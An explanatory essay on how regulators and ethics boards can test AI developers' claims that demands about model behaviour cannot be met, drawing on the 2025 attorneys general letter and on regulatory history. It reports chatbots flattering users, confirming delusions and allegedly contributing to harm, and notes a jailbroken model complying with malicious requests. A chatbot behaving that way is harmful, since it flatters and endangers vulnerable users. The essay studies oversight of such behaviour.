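# Technical competence in overseeing AI values: how regulators and ethics boards judge what developers say cannot be done

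## What overseers are asked to judge

Attorneys general, regulators, procurement offices, courts and ethics boards increasingly tell AI developers how their models should behave, for example that a chatbot must not flatter, mislead or endanger its users. Value specification means stating how an AI system should behave and what it should give weight to, and then getting it to behave that way. Developers sometimes respond to a demand with an infeasibility claim, which says that nobody can build what is being asked for. Most of the officials who receive these claims are not engineers. Unlike the developer, they don't know how hard the change is or how much the developer has tried, a gap that economists call information asymmetry. Technical competence in oversight means being able to tell a real obstacle from an unwillingness to act, despite that gap.

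### The letter of December 2025

On 9 December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 US states and territories sent a joint letter to thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and small makers of companion chatbots such as Replika and Chai AI. The Attorneys General (2025) insisted that the companies curb "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. They defined sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. They defined delusional outputs as those that are false or likely to mislead the user, and included "anthropomorphic" outputs, in which the software talks as though it were a person. They tied such outputs to several deaths, among them the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California, and to hospital stays for psychosis.

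The Attorneys General also give a technical diagnosis in the letter. They put much of the blame on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give more answers like the highly rated ones. People tend to rate agreement highly, so RLHF can teach a model to agree. The Attorneys General single out one version, in which the company rewards the model when ordinary users click thumbs-up.

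The states then make sixteen numbered demands. The companies should test their models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before release and publish the results. They should recall products whose outputs they cannot control, permanently display a warning on the screen where users type, and separate safety decisions from revenue decisions. They should submit to independent audits, let outside researchers publish findings without the company's approval, log incidents publicly and notify any user who received a harmful output. They should prevent children's accounts from receiving unlawful outputs that encourage grooming, drug use, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents. The states wanted commitments by 16 January 2026. They also wanted meetings with officials in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys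 General* (2025).

By a rough count, only three of the sixteen demands directly require a model to behave differently: the one for tests that ensure no harmful outputs, the one about children's accounts, and one that chatbots fit their conversation to the user's age. The other thirteen mostly concern staff, procedures, warnings and disclosure.

Joint letters of this kind have no legal force, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* noted, but they put companies on notice and strengthen a later lawsuit. No formal reply from any of the thirteen companies appears to be public. Lawsuits followed, including the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Eleven days later, a coalition of 42 attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a binding order to hand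 over documents. Its subjects included "model sycophancy", according to Lyn (2026), *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Five of them (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia) had signed the letter. They want court orders that would change how ChatGPT deals with young users. They also want to restrict models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure that these are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). In November Oregon also sued OpenAI, and Virginia and Oregon sued the companies behind Grok, xAI's chatbot, over sexualised images. The states have yet to prove these allegations.

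The companies' position is known mainly from their responses to these later actions. WTOP News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported that after the subpoena, OpenAI pointed to measures it already had, including age prediction and tools for parents. In October, OpenAI called its protections for young users "industry-leading" and promised more, but said that "no system can be perfect" (quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). xAI, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, said it had promptly tightened Grok's protections once "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

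None of these statements is an outright claim that something is impossible. The remark about perfection comes closest, and it is true, but it answers only a demand for perfection, and most of the sixteen demands are for something else. An overseer therefore has to work out what a developer is claiming before checking it, and that takes some knowledge of where a chatbot's behaviour comes from.

### How a model gets its behaviour

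A developer shapes a chatbot at several stages, and a change can take minutes at one stage but months at another.

Some developers begin with a behaviour specification, a document that describes how the model should act. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Rewriting a paragraph takes almost no engineering work, though the argument over the wording may be long. The new paragraph has no effect until the developer uses it to train or instruct a model, and even then adherence, the rate at which behaviour matches the document, is below 100%.

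Training has two main stages. In the first, the developer fits the model to an enormous amount of text, which takes months and, for the largest models, costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers do not repeat this stage to fix flattery. In the second stage, which includes RLHF, the developer adjusts the model's habits with examples and ratings. A round of this may take days or weeks, plus the time to repeat the safety tests. Habits learned this way show up across many situations, including ones nobody foresaw, which also makes the training hard to target. A model trained to agree less may also become colder or more argumentative, or may start to dispute things the user has right, and engineers find this out only by testing the result.

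The system prompt is a set of plain-language instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. An engineer can edit it in minutes and reverse the edit as quickly. Virginia's lawsuit over Grok is based partly on its system prompt. WTVR's *Virginia files 'spicy mode' lawsuit against Elon Musk's businesses* reports the state's allegation that Grok's published prompt included the instruction to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that a person is underage. Deleting those sentences would have required no research, but it might not have been enough, because a system prompt is only one influence on the output, and a long conversation or a persistent user can outweigh it.

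A filter is usually a separate, smaller model that reads the user's message or the chatbot's reply and blocks whatever it classifies as dangerous. A developer can add one without changing the main model, often within weeks. The difficulty is that filters make mistakes. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of harmful replies but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. In a million replies, it will block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, or about a hundred harmless replies for each harmful one. A looser setting blocks fewer harmless replies but misses more harmful ones. Companies can also build ordinary product features, such as parental controls, reminders to take a break and limits on who may use a tool, much as they build any other software.

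A developer may be right that it cannot retrain a model by 16 January and still be able to change the system prompt tonight. Overseers learn very little from a developer's claim that a change is infeasible unless the developer specifies which layer it means, such as the model's training or its system prompt.

In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced three terms that help locate a failure. The ideal specification is the behaviour people want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The design specification is what developers build from, which for a chatbot includes the behaviour document and the reward signals used in training. The revealed specification is the description that best fits what the finished system does.

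For the chatbots in the letter, the ideal is roughly a companion that is kind to people in distress without confirming their delusions. One reply the Attorneys General quoted, "Crazy people don't ask 'Am I crazy'", is part of the revealed specification. The gap between the two could come from a bad design or from a good design that training failed to instil. Officials can look for a bad design by reading documents, if they can get them, but they can find a training failure only by testing the model. The design can also contradict itself, since a written rule against flattery does little if the reward signal reinforces flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec already contained an instruction against sycophancy in April 2025, when the company released a flattering model and withdrew it within days.

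### Five things that "we cannot do it" may mean

A developer that says it cannot meet a demand may mean any of five things, and the letter contains material for all five.

A proof may show that a demand cannot be met, but an overseer should ask exactly what the proof covers. The Attorneys General wrote that developers must ensure their products do not provide delusional outputs, and their definition makes every false statement delusional, so their demand, taken literally, is for a chatbot that is never wrong. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli showed in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that no language model can learn every computable function, so a model used as a general problem solver will sometimes give false answers. The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Adam Kalai and colleagues noted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a system could avoid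 false answers by answering a fixed set of questions correctly and saying "I don't know" to everything else, but such a system would be of little use to most people. Neither result bears on whether a developer can stop a chatbot from telling a child to hide things from her parents.

A developer may be unable to meet a demand because nobody yet knows how. The demand about children's accounts would require the companies to *prevent* certain outputs. Developers know several ways to make such outputs rarer, but none has demonstrated a method that works against every rewording, every role-play and every conversation that drifts over several weeks. The demand about self-improving models in the October lawsuits is a clearer example, since researchers have no accepted test by which OpenAI could show that a model is aligned with human values, let alone that its successors would be. Unlike a proof,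 a claim that nobody knows how to do something can go out of date. One made honestly in January may be false by the autumn because a rival has published a method.

The developer may be able to comply, but only by spending more money, making the product less useful or releasing it later. For example, to fit a conversation to the user's age, a company must first estimate that age or verify it. It can guess from how people write, which will lead it to treat some adults as children, or ask for identity documents, which means holding sensitive data on everybody. OpenAI chose to build age prediction, so it is possible in some form. Publishing test results before each release takes time, and companies are racing to release. The same expense also affects companies differently. A monitoring team that Google would hardly notice could bankrupt the maker of a small companion app. In such cases "cannot"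 means "cannot without sacrifices we think unreasonable", and engineers are not especially qualified to judge whether the sacrifices are reasonable.

The developer may be able to comply now but have chosen not to. This category includes the demands for the on-screen warning, named executives who answer for harmful outputs, complaint channels, and permission for outside researchers to publish, since none of these needs a discovery in machine learning. A company may have decent reasons to refuse (people stop noticing a warning that never goes away), but it should have to present them as reasons for not wanting to comply. Virginia makes this kind of accusation in its case against Grok's makers. The state argues that most major developers designed their products so that users could not produce sexualised images, and that the defendants declined to. If the comparison holds, the rivals' products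 are strong evidence against any claim that the defendants were unable to do the same. After a global backlash in January 2026, the defendants also stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images, a restriction they could presumably have imposed at launch. Virginia says that paying users went on making sexualised images, so the speed of that fix does not show that it was adequate.

Finally, the demand may be too vague for anyone to meet. "Single-minded pursuit of approval" describes a motive, but testers see only the chatbot's replies. Two careful testers could disagree about whether praising a mediocre poem is sycophantic, or whether "I'm sorry to hear that" is anthropomorphic and therefore delusional. A company could then sincerely claim either that it complies or that compliance is impossible. The overseer can fix this by replacing the adjective with a test. For example, in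 a thousand conversations where a simulated user says that strangers are sending her coded messages, the chatbot may confirm the belief no more than a stated number of times. Writing such a test takes some expertise, and an overseer without it may also make demands that fail to address the problem. The letter calls for mandatory training for everyone who provides RLHF feedback, but its own example of harmful feedback is the clicks of ordinary users, and no company can train several hundred million people.

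### Who judges, and the two errors open to them

Several kinds of body have to sort claims in this way, and their powers differ a good deal.

| Overseer | What it can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| State attorney general (US) | Documents, by subpoena; changes of conduct and penalties, through a lawsuit or settlement | Must show a breach of existing law |
| Regulator, such as the European Commission's AI Office | Information, access to general-purpose models for evaluation, corrective measures, fines | Can enforce only the duties in its statute |
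| Court | Testimony, documents, orders to act or stop | Decides one case at a time, often on the word of experts whom the parties pay |
| Procurement office | Contract terms and tests before purchase | Has no hold on a developer that does not need the sale |
| Board committee | Internal documents and staff time; at some companies, a halt to a release | Depends on the company for its powers |
| Ethics board | Usually nothing; it can advise, publish or resign | The developer may ignore it |

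The attorneys general work mostly with laws that predate chatbots. The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* traces their approach to a February 2025 analysis by their national association, which identified consumer protection, children's privacy and data protection statutes as the main tools. These statutes bear more directly on whether a company misled people than on what it could have built, so a state can sometimes win without addressing the technical question. Settlements can also require changes to a product. In August 2026 Meta agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. To negotiate such a deal, the states need someone who knows which measures are worth asking for. That expertise can come from outside the attorney general's office. At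 least six states had earlier hired outside law firms for cases against technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*, though law firms may also lack engineering expertise.

All of these bodies can make two kinds of error. They can accept an infeasibility claim from a developer that could have complied, in which case the harm continues and other companies learn that the excuse works. They can also enforce a demand that the developer had no means of meeting, which can drive a useful product off the market or push the company towards crude compliance. For example, a developer that faces ruin over any bad reply about suicide may have its chatbot refuse to discuss the subject at all, even with a teenager who wants to talk.

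ChatGPT for Teens shows how easily an official could make either error. OpenAI introduced it in August 2026 with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content, which suggests that the company could have done more sooner and is consistent with the states' account. In October, Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media and technology for families, reported that some of the protections did not work as intended. This could equally be because the company was careless or because the problem is hard, and the public evidence is not enough to tell which.

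How much an overseer needs to know depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the developer could comply without an intolerable burden. Let *H* be the loss from excusing a developer that could have complied, and *C* the loss from enforcing against one that could not. Leaving aside the ordinary burden of compliance, excusing has an expected loss of *pH* and enforcing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. Enforcing therefore has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If the harm from wrongly excusing a developer is nine times as bad as a wrongful penalty, an overseer should enforce even if it thinks the chance that the developer could comply is only slightly above 10%. If the wrongful penalty is three times as bad as the harm, the overseer needs to be more than 75% sure.

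These numbers are invented, and no attorney general does this calculation on paper, but the inequality still helps show when expertise matters. If an overseer's estimate of *p* is close to the threshold, a better estimate can reverse the decision, and an official who cannot question the developer's account has to guess. If the estimate is far from the threshold, the overseer will reach the same decision with or without an engineer's help.

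## The view that public bodies need their own engineers

An overseer can narrow the gap in knowledge between itself and a developer by hiring engineers. Supporters of this view argue that when a regulator asks a developer whether its chatbot could flatter people less, nearly everything it receives is the developer's own work, including the documents, the test results and the estimate of what a change would cost. Officials who can't repeat any of the tests can ask for more documents, but those will come from the same people. An outside consultant may not help much, because many of the people who know how to train large models work for a developer or would like to. Supporters conclude that a regulator needs staff who are independent of the developer and can run tests themselves, because otherwise it has to take the developer's word.

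Reuel, Soder and colleagues argued in *Position* (2024) that regulators who do not understand how developers build AI will struggle to detect violations or scrutinise developers' claims. They also expected regulators' technical knowledge to deter violations, since a company is more likely to comply if it thinks officials would notice a breach.

In November 2026 three think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers sent EU leaders an open letter about the EU's AI Act. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found. The European Commission's AI Office had sent developers its first formal requests for information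 on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself, but it would need engineers as well as lawyers to do so.

Suppose a developer says that the only way to reduce flattery is to retrain its model, which would make the model worse at everything else. An engineer with access could add a paragraph to the system prompt telling the model not to flatter, run the same thousand conversations with and without that paragraph, and count the flattering replies. If flattery falls by half and the model does as well as before on other tasks, the developer was wrong about at least half of the problem. If nothing changes, the developer's claim is more credible, and the engineer can ask which kinds of retraining it has tried. An official without an engineer would have only the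 developer's claim and could not tell these two cases apart.

Public engineers cannot measure something if no method for measuring it exists. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues compared policy documents from the EU, the US and China with current research, and found that many requirements relied on tools that did not exist or did not work well. For example, Chinese rules told companies to keep their recommendation systems oriented towards "mainstream values", but the available training methods could not make a model follow chosen values all the time. Some of the tools have improved since. Engineers can still help by telling an attorney general that a demand is beyond current methods, especially before it is sent to thirteen companies.

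### What kind of expertise a regulator needs

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished contributory expertise from interactional expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field and add to it. People with interactional expertise can discuss the work competently with specialists, follow their disputes and ask good questions, but they cannot do the work. They acquire this ability mostly by talking with specialists over a long period, and Collins and Evans thought that reading alone would not be enough.

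Collins had spent decades studying gravitational-wave physicists, and he tested the idea on himself. In an experiment published in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist each wrote answers to seven questions about the field, and nine researchers from the field tried to identify the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two chose Collins. The experiment was small, and it tested only whether he could talk like a physicist, not whether he would have noticed if one had misled him about what a detector could do.

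Interactional expertise is enough for much of an overseer's work. An official who has it would ask which layer of the system a developer means when it says "we cannot", and would notice if an answer about retraining ignored the system prompt. The head of the AI Office's safety unit, Matthieu Delescluse, will probably have to rely on it. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and a long career in areas such as telecoms policy, but no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting.

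Running a test takes contributory expertise in testing models, but not necessarily in building them. An engineer can measure how often a chatbot confirms delusions without being able to train one. The view is therefore most plausible if it calls for a mixed staff, with some people who can evaluate models and others who know enough about training to question the developer's engineers. Some critics expect interactional expertise to stop being enough as AI systems become too capable for even specialists to follow.

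### How California caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-documented case in which a regulator's engineers worked through a company's technical excuses until none remained.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on American roads. They fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them around California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test, in which a car runs on rollers in a laboratory.

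The university published its results in May 2014. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen to explain them. For about a year the company blamed "various technical issues and unexpected in-use conditions", as the EPA later put it in its notice of violation. In December 2014 Volkswagen recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update that was supposed to solve the problem.

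A regulator without a laboratory might have ended its investigation there. In May 2015 CARB's engineers began testing cars that had received the update, on rollers and on the road, and found that it had helped only a little. They then designed a new laboratory test that repeated one phase of the standard test, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose as the test went on. They also investigated why the cars' own diagnostic systems had not detected the excess. None of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results, which CARB showed to the company on 8 July.

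Volkswagen still did not confess until the regulators threatened its sales. A carmaker needs a certificate to sell each new model year, and CARB and the EPA made clear that they would not certify the 2016 diesels until Volkswagen explained the emissions. On 3 September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed a "defeat device", software that used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to recognise a laboratory test, and ran the full emission controls only then. About 11 million cars worldwide contained it.

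There was a real engineering problem behind the excuses. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it admitted that its supervisors had realised they could not design a diesel engine that met the stricter US limits and also attracted enough customers. So Volkswagen could have complied by selling a more expensive or less appealing car, or no diesel at all. The BMW was evidence that a diesel car could be much cleaner on the road, though it was larger and more expensive.

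The case supports the view with some qualifications. Outsiders, not CARB's engineers, discovered the discrepancy, because Volkswagen had written the software to pass the regulators' test and the outsiders used a different one. Engineers were also not enough without the power and the will to use their findings. By 2011 the European Commission's own research centre had measured diesel cars that emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and a European Parliament inquiry later criticised the Commission and national governments for failing to follow this up. CARB also had a legal limit in grams per mile, whereas an AI regulator's engineers would first have to turn a word such as "sycophancy" into a test.

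### Whom public bodies employ now

Only the AI Office can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Published figures for its staff range from 36 to about 145, but they do not all cover the same people.

The largest figures cover the whole AI Office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament before August 2026 that it had more than 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* gave a figure of about 145 in August. Many of them promote research and innovation or do other work unrelated to policing developers. The smallest figures cover only the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted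 36 people there in late July, and tportal gave 37 a few days later. Virkkunen told Parliament the unit had over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The New York Times also gave a figure of about 40 in late September, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The unit's counts may differ because they were made on different dates or included different kinds of contract.

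A second unit deals with regulation and compliance. Together the two units employed 71 people around the beginning of August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. This is probably the fairest count of the people who enforce the rules, although it includes some lawyers and policy officers.

According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to raise the number to 160 by 2030. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* attributes the same target to a report by Pour Demain, one of the think tanks behind the November letter, and says it covers the supervision of general-purpose models. The target is therefore comparable to the 71 or the 36, not the 145. Politis reported that the Commission expected about 40 more posts in the two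 units during 2027, which would bring them to roughly 110 if nobody left.

The Office has grown slowly. The Commission announced in May 2024 that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Months later Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted only about 85, with around 30 of them working on the AI Act. The Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025.

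A Scientific Panel of 60 experts also advises the Office and national authorities. Its members serve two-year terms and cover topics such as systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The Act requires them to be independent of AI providers, and the panel can formally alert the Office to a risk. Its members can help an inspector design a test or interpret a strange result, but advisers who meet from time to time can't replace staff who work on a case every day.

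National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. Article 70 of the Act obliges each member state to give them a "sufficient number of personnel permanently available", whose expertise must include an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. The article sets no minimum number. Every two years, governments must report to the Commission on whether their authorities have adequate resources, so the first assessment of each authority comes from its own government. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies building capacity as a considerable challenge for member states. The paper is about sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under an authority's supervision, and which need some of the same scarce people.

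Britain's AI Security Institute has more technical staff than the EU's AI Office but less power. It had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The institute tests advanced models but has no statute to enforce, so it depends on developers for access to unreleased models. The AI Office can demand access and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing.

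The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also works mainly through voluntary agreements. The department does not appear to publish a headcount for it. In September 2025 the center published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It could run the models without the company's help because anyone can download them. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Like Virginia's comparison of Grok with its rivals, these results count against a developer's claim that something cannot be done, though the Commerce Department has an interest in American companies doing better.

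In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that recent American proposals depend on a public body with deep technical and legal capacity, and that no such body exists. They want Congress to create one.

Public buyers of AI have similar gaps. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI. It found that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts for this work as of February 2026, according to Military Times. As of April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy remained incomplete. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured. The Pentagon agreed with the auditors' recommendations, but it had already had four years to staff the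 office, which suggests that creating posts is not enough to get them filled.

### Pay and turnover

Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that recent AI Office job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, on which EU staff pay little tax. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Paying everyone in the 36-person unit the top advertised salary would cost about $4.3 million a year, about what four or five of those company employees earn.

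Even 160 people at $120,000 each would cost less than $20 million a year in salaries, a small sum for the EU. The main obstacle seems to be pay and hiring rules. The EU has rigid pay scales, and its recruitment takes months, during which some candidates accept other jobs. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance nationalities. Britain's institute avoids several of these problems because it can pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It also began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million.

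Engineers join government for reasons besides money. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, the British institute hired, in its first three months, people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies. The AI Office has hired at least one former Google employee. But Reuel and colleagues cited American figures, published in 2017, showing that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government and over 65% into industry. The figures are old, and the pay gap between government and industry has grown since.

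Public bodies also lose people, including to each other. At least two AI Office employees moved to the British institute in 2025, according to Transformer. Another, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor, joined the Office in early 2025 and had left by August 2026, according to tportal. AI companies have high turnover too. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits and 67% of OpenAI's stayed at least two years. No comparable figure seems to exist for the public bodies. However, a company with thousands of employees can replace one evaluator more easily than a unit of 36 can.

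The problem is harder for smaller overseers. An attorney general's office that needs a model evaluator for two cases a year can't offer that person much of a career. Several states could share a team, as they already share investigations, or borrow staff from a national institute.

### Capture and the Boeing 737 MAX

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, which can happen when it depends on that industry for knowledge. Critics of public expertise can point to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had plenty of engineers and still certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

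Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the aircraft's nose down when that sensor indicated it was too high. In both crashes, that sensor's reading was wrong. Under a long-standing arrangement, employees paid by Boeing carried out many of the safety checks on the FAA's behalf. The FAA delegated more of the work as certification went on. By November 2016 it had handed over 79 of the 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

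During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Boeing did not submit certification documents that described the change. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers did not. Reuel and colleagues cite the case as a failure of expertise, in which the software was wrongly classed as low-risk because FAA engineers did not fully grasp the risks of MCAS.

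An AI regulator could come to depend on developers in the same way. If Collins and Evans are right, officials acquire interactional expertise by spending long periods with specialists, and many specialists in large models work for the developers. An official who learns from them what is feasible may also come to believe that something is infeasible when they have only decided not to try it. Industry can also influence regulation through technical standards. Reuel and colleagues note that regulators often leave the details of a rule to standards bodies, which rely mainly on contributions from the companies concerned. Low public pay adds another risk, since an inspector who hopes to earn ten times as much at a laboratory has a reason not to antagonize it.

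Supporters reply that the 737 MAX case strengthens the argument for public engineers, because the FAA had delegated checks that its own staff should have done. Congress drew a similar conclusion in 2020, when it barred the FAA from delegating the approval of critical design features until its own staff had reviewed the assumptions about how pilots would respond. CARB's experience supports this reply too. Its engineers also spent months in meetings with Volkswagen, but they could compare the company's claims with measurements from their own laboratory.

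The reply is good but incomplete. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own specialists and sided with Boeing, in one case over the protection of the 737 MAX's rudder cables. Those specialists understood the problem and objected, so hiring more of them would not have changed the decision. Public bodies can take some precautions against this, such as publishing test results, recording why a manager overruled a specialist, and making inspectors wait before they join a company they have inspected. But a long waiting period would make the jobs harder to fill, and public bodies already struggle to attract applicants at the salaries they offer.

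## The view that the developer should have to prove it

An overseer that cannot hire enough engineers can try to change the rules so that it needs fewer of them. Supporters of this approach want to shift the burden of proof to the developer, so that the developer loses if the evidence is missing. If a state has to prove that OpenAI could make its chatbot flatter people less, for example, every gap in the state's knowledge helps OpenAI. Supporters would instead make OpenAI prove that it could not, so that those gaps count against the company and officials can enforce the demand without knowing how hard the change would be.

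The argument for this view is that the developer can most easily find out whether something can be done. It can run a new system prompt through a thousand test conversations in an afternoon, and it already knows which kinds of retraining it has tried. If missing evidence counts in the developer's favor, it has a reason not to run such tests, or at least not to keep records of them. Requiring the developer to prove its claim gives it a reason to run the tests and show the results. An honest developer that has tried hard and failed should find this rule tolerable, because it can present its failed attempts as evidence.

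Congress put a rule of this kind into the Clean Air Act of 1970. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided the lawsuit that followed, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, in 1973, and the case remains a good test of how the idea works in practice.

### The Clean Air Act of 1970

Congress had some reason to doubt what carmakers told it about engineering. In March 1964 the companies told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year, according to Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*. In June the state certified four devices as practical and reasonably priced. Three were catalytic converters, which turn pollutants into harmless gases, and came from outside suppliers. Under California law, the certification meant that all new cars would soon need exhaust controls. By August the carmakers had found that they could meet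 the requirement in 1966 with their own devices. The federal government later accused them of conspiring for years to keep such technology off the market, and the case ended in a settlement, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars from the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the 1970 limits allowed. This was a technology-forcing rule, which sets a standard industry does not yet meet in order to make it develop the means. Lee Iacocca, then a senior Ford executive, warned that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles", as quoted in the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*.

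Congress also gave the companies a way out. The head of the EPA could suspend the limits for one year, but only if he found that four conditions held:

- the suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
- the company had made "all good faith efforts" to meet the limits;
- the company had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough;
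- a study by the National Academy of Sciences, together with other information, had not indicated that the technology was available.

The third condition put the burden on the companies. The fourth gave the EPA an opinion from scientists who worked for neither side.

Five manufacturers applied for the suspension in spring 1972: Volvo, Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and International Harvester, which made light trucks. Carmakers and their suppliers had tested about 500 vehicles. Only one had met both limits, and none had done so over 50,000 miles, which the law treated as a car's useful life. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused the suspension anyway. He argued that he could predict from the companies' own data that they could comply by 1975, so they had not proved that they couldn't.

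### How the court divided the burden

The EPA had estimated a car's emissions late in life with a simple formula:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

To predict the emissions of Ford's cars at 50,000 miles, the EPA multiplied their emissions at 4,000 miles by average factors of 0.80 for hydrocarbons and 0.83 for carbon monoxide, so it expected the cars to get cleaner as they aged. The National Academy of Sciences had used a factor of 2.5. A car that emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles (an invented figure) would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles by the EPA's factor, which is under the limit of 0.41, but 0.75 grams by the Academy's, which is over it. General Motors had done little testing of the best type of catalyst, so the EPA took emissions from General Motors cars without a catalyst and calculated what they would be with one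 that other companies, mainly Ford, had tested.

The judges split the burden of proof between the companies and the EPA. The companies had to produce the test data, because they held it, and to show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the technology was unavailable. The judges found that they had done this, since the only real measurements showed cars failing. The EPA had devised a forecasting method and was using it to override those measurements, so it then had to show that the method was reliable, which it failed to do. The judges also noted that proving a negative is often very difficult, which was a further reason not to put the whole burden on the companies.

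The judges decided how much proof to require by comparing the two possible errors. The Academy had estimated that suspending the limits for one year would have only a small effect on total pollution. A mistaken refusal could harm an industry on which roughly one American job in seven depended. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued for the opposite conclusion because he thought the agency could correct a mistaken refusal later by relaxing the limits, but probably couldn't reverse a mistaken suspension. The judges replied that relaxing the limits late would hurt whichever company had worked hardest to meet them. Ford seemed to be ahead, and emission controls made cars drive worse. If Ford prepared its factories for the strict limits and the EPA then relaxed them to suit a slower rival, Ford would be selling the less attractive car. An AI developer that gave up users to make its chatbot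 less flattering would have the same complaint if regulators later excused its competitors.

The judges sent the case back to Ruckelshaus without ordering a suspension. He had not yet decided whether the companies had acted in good faith.

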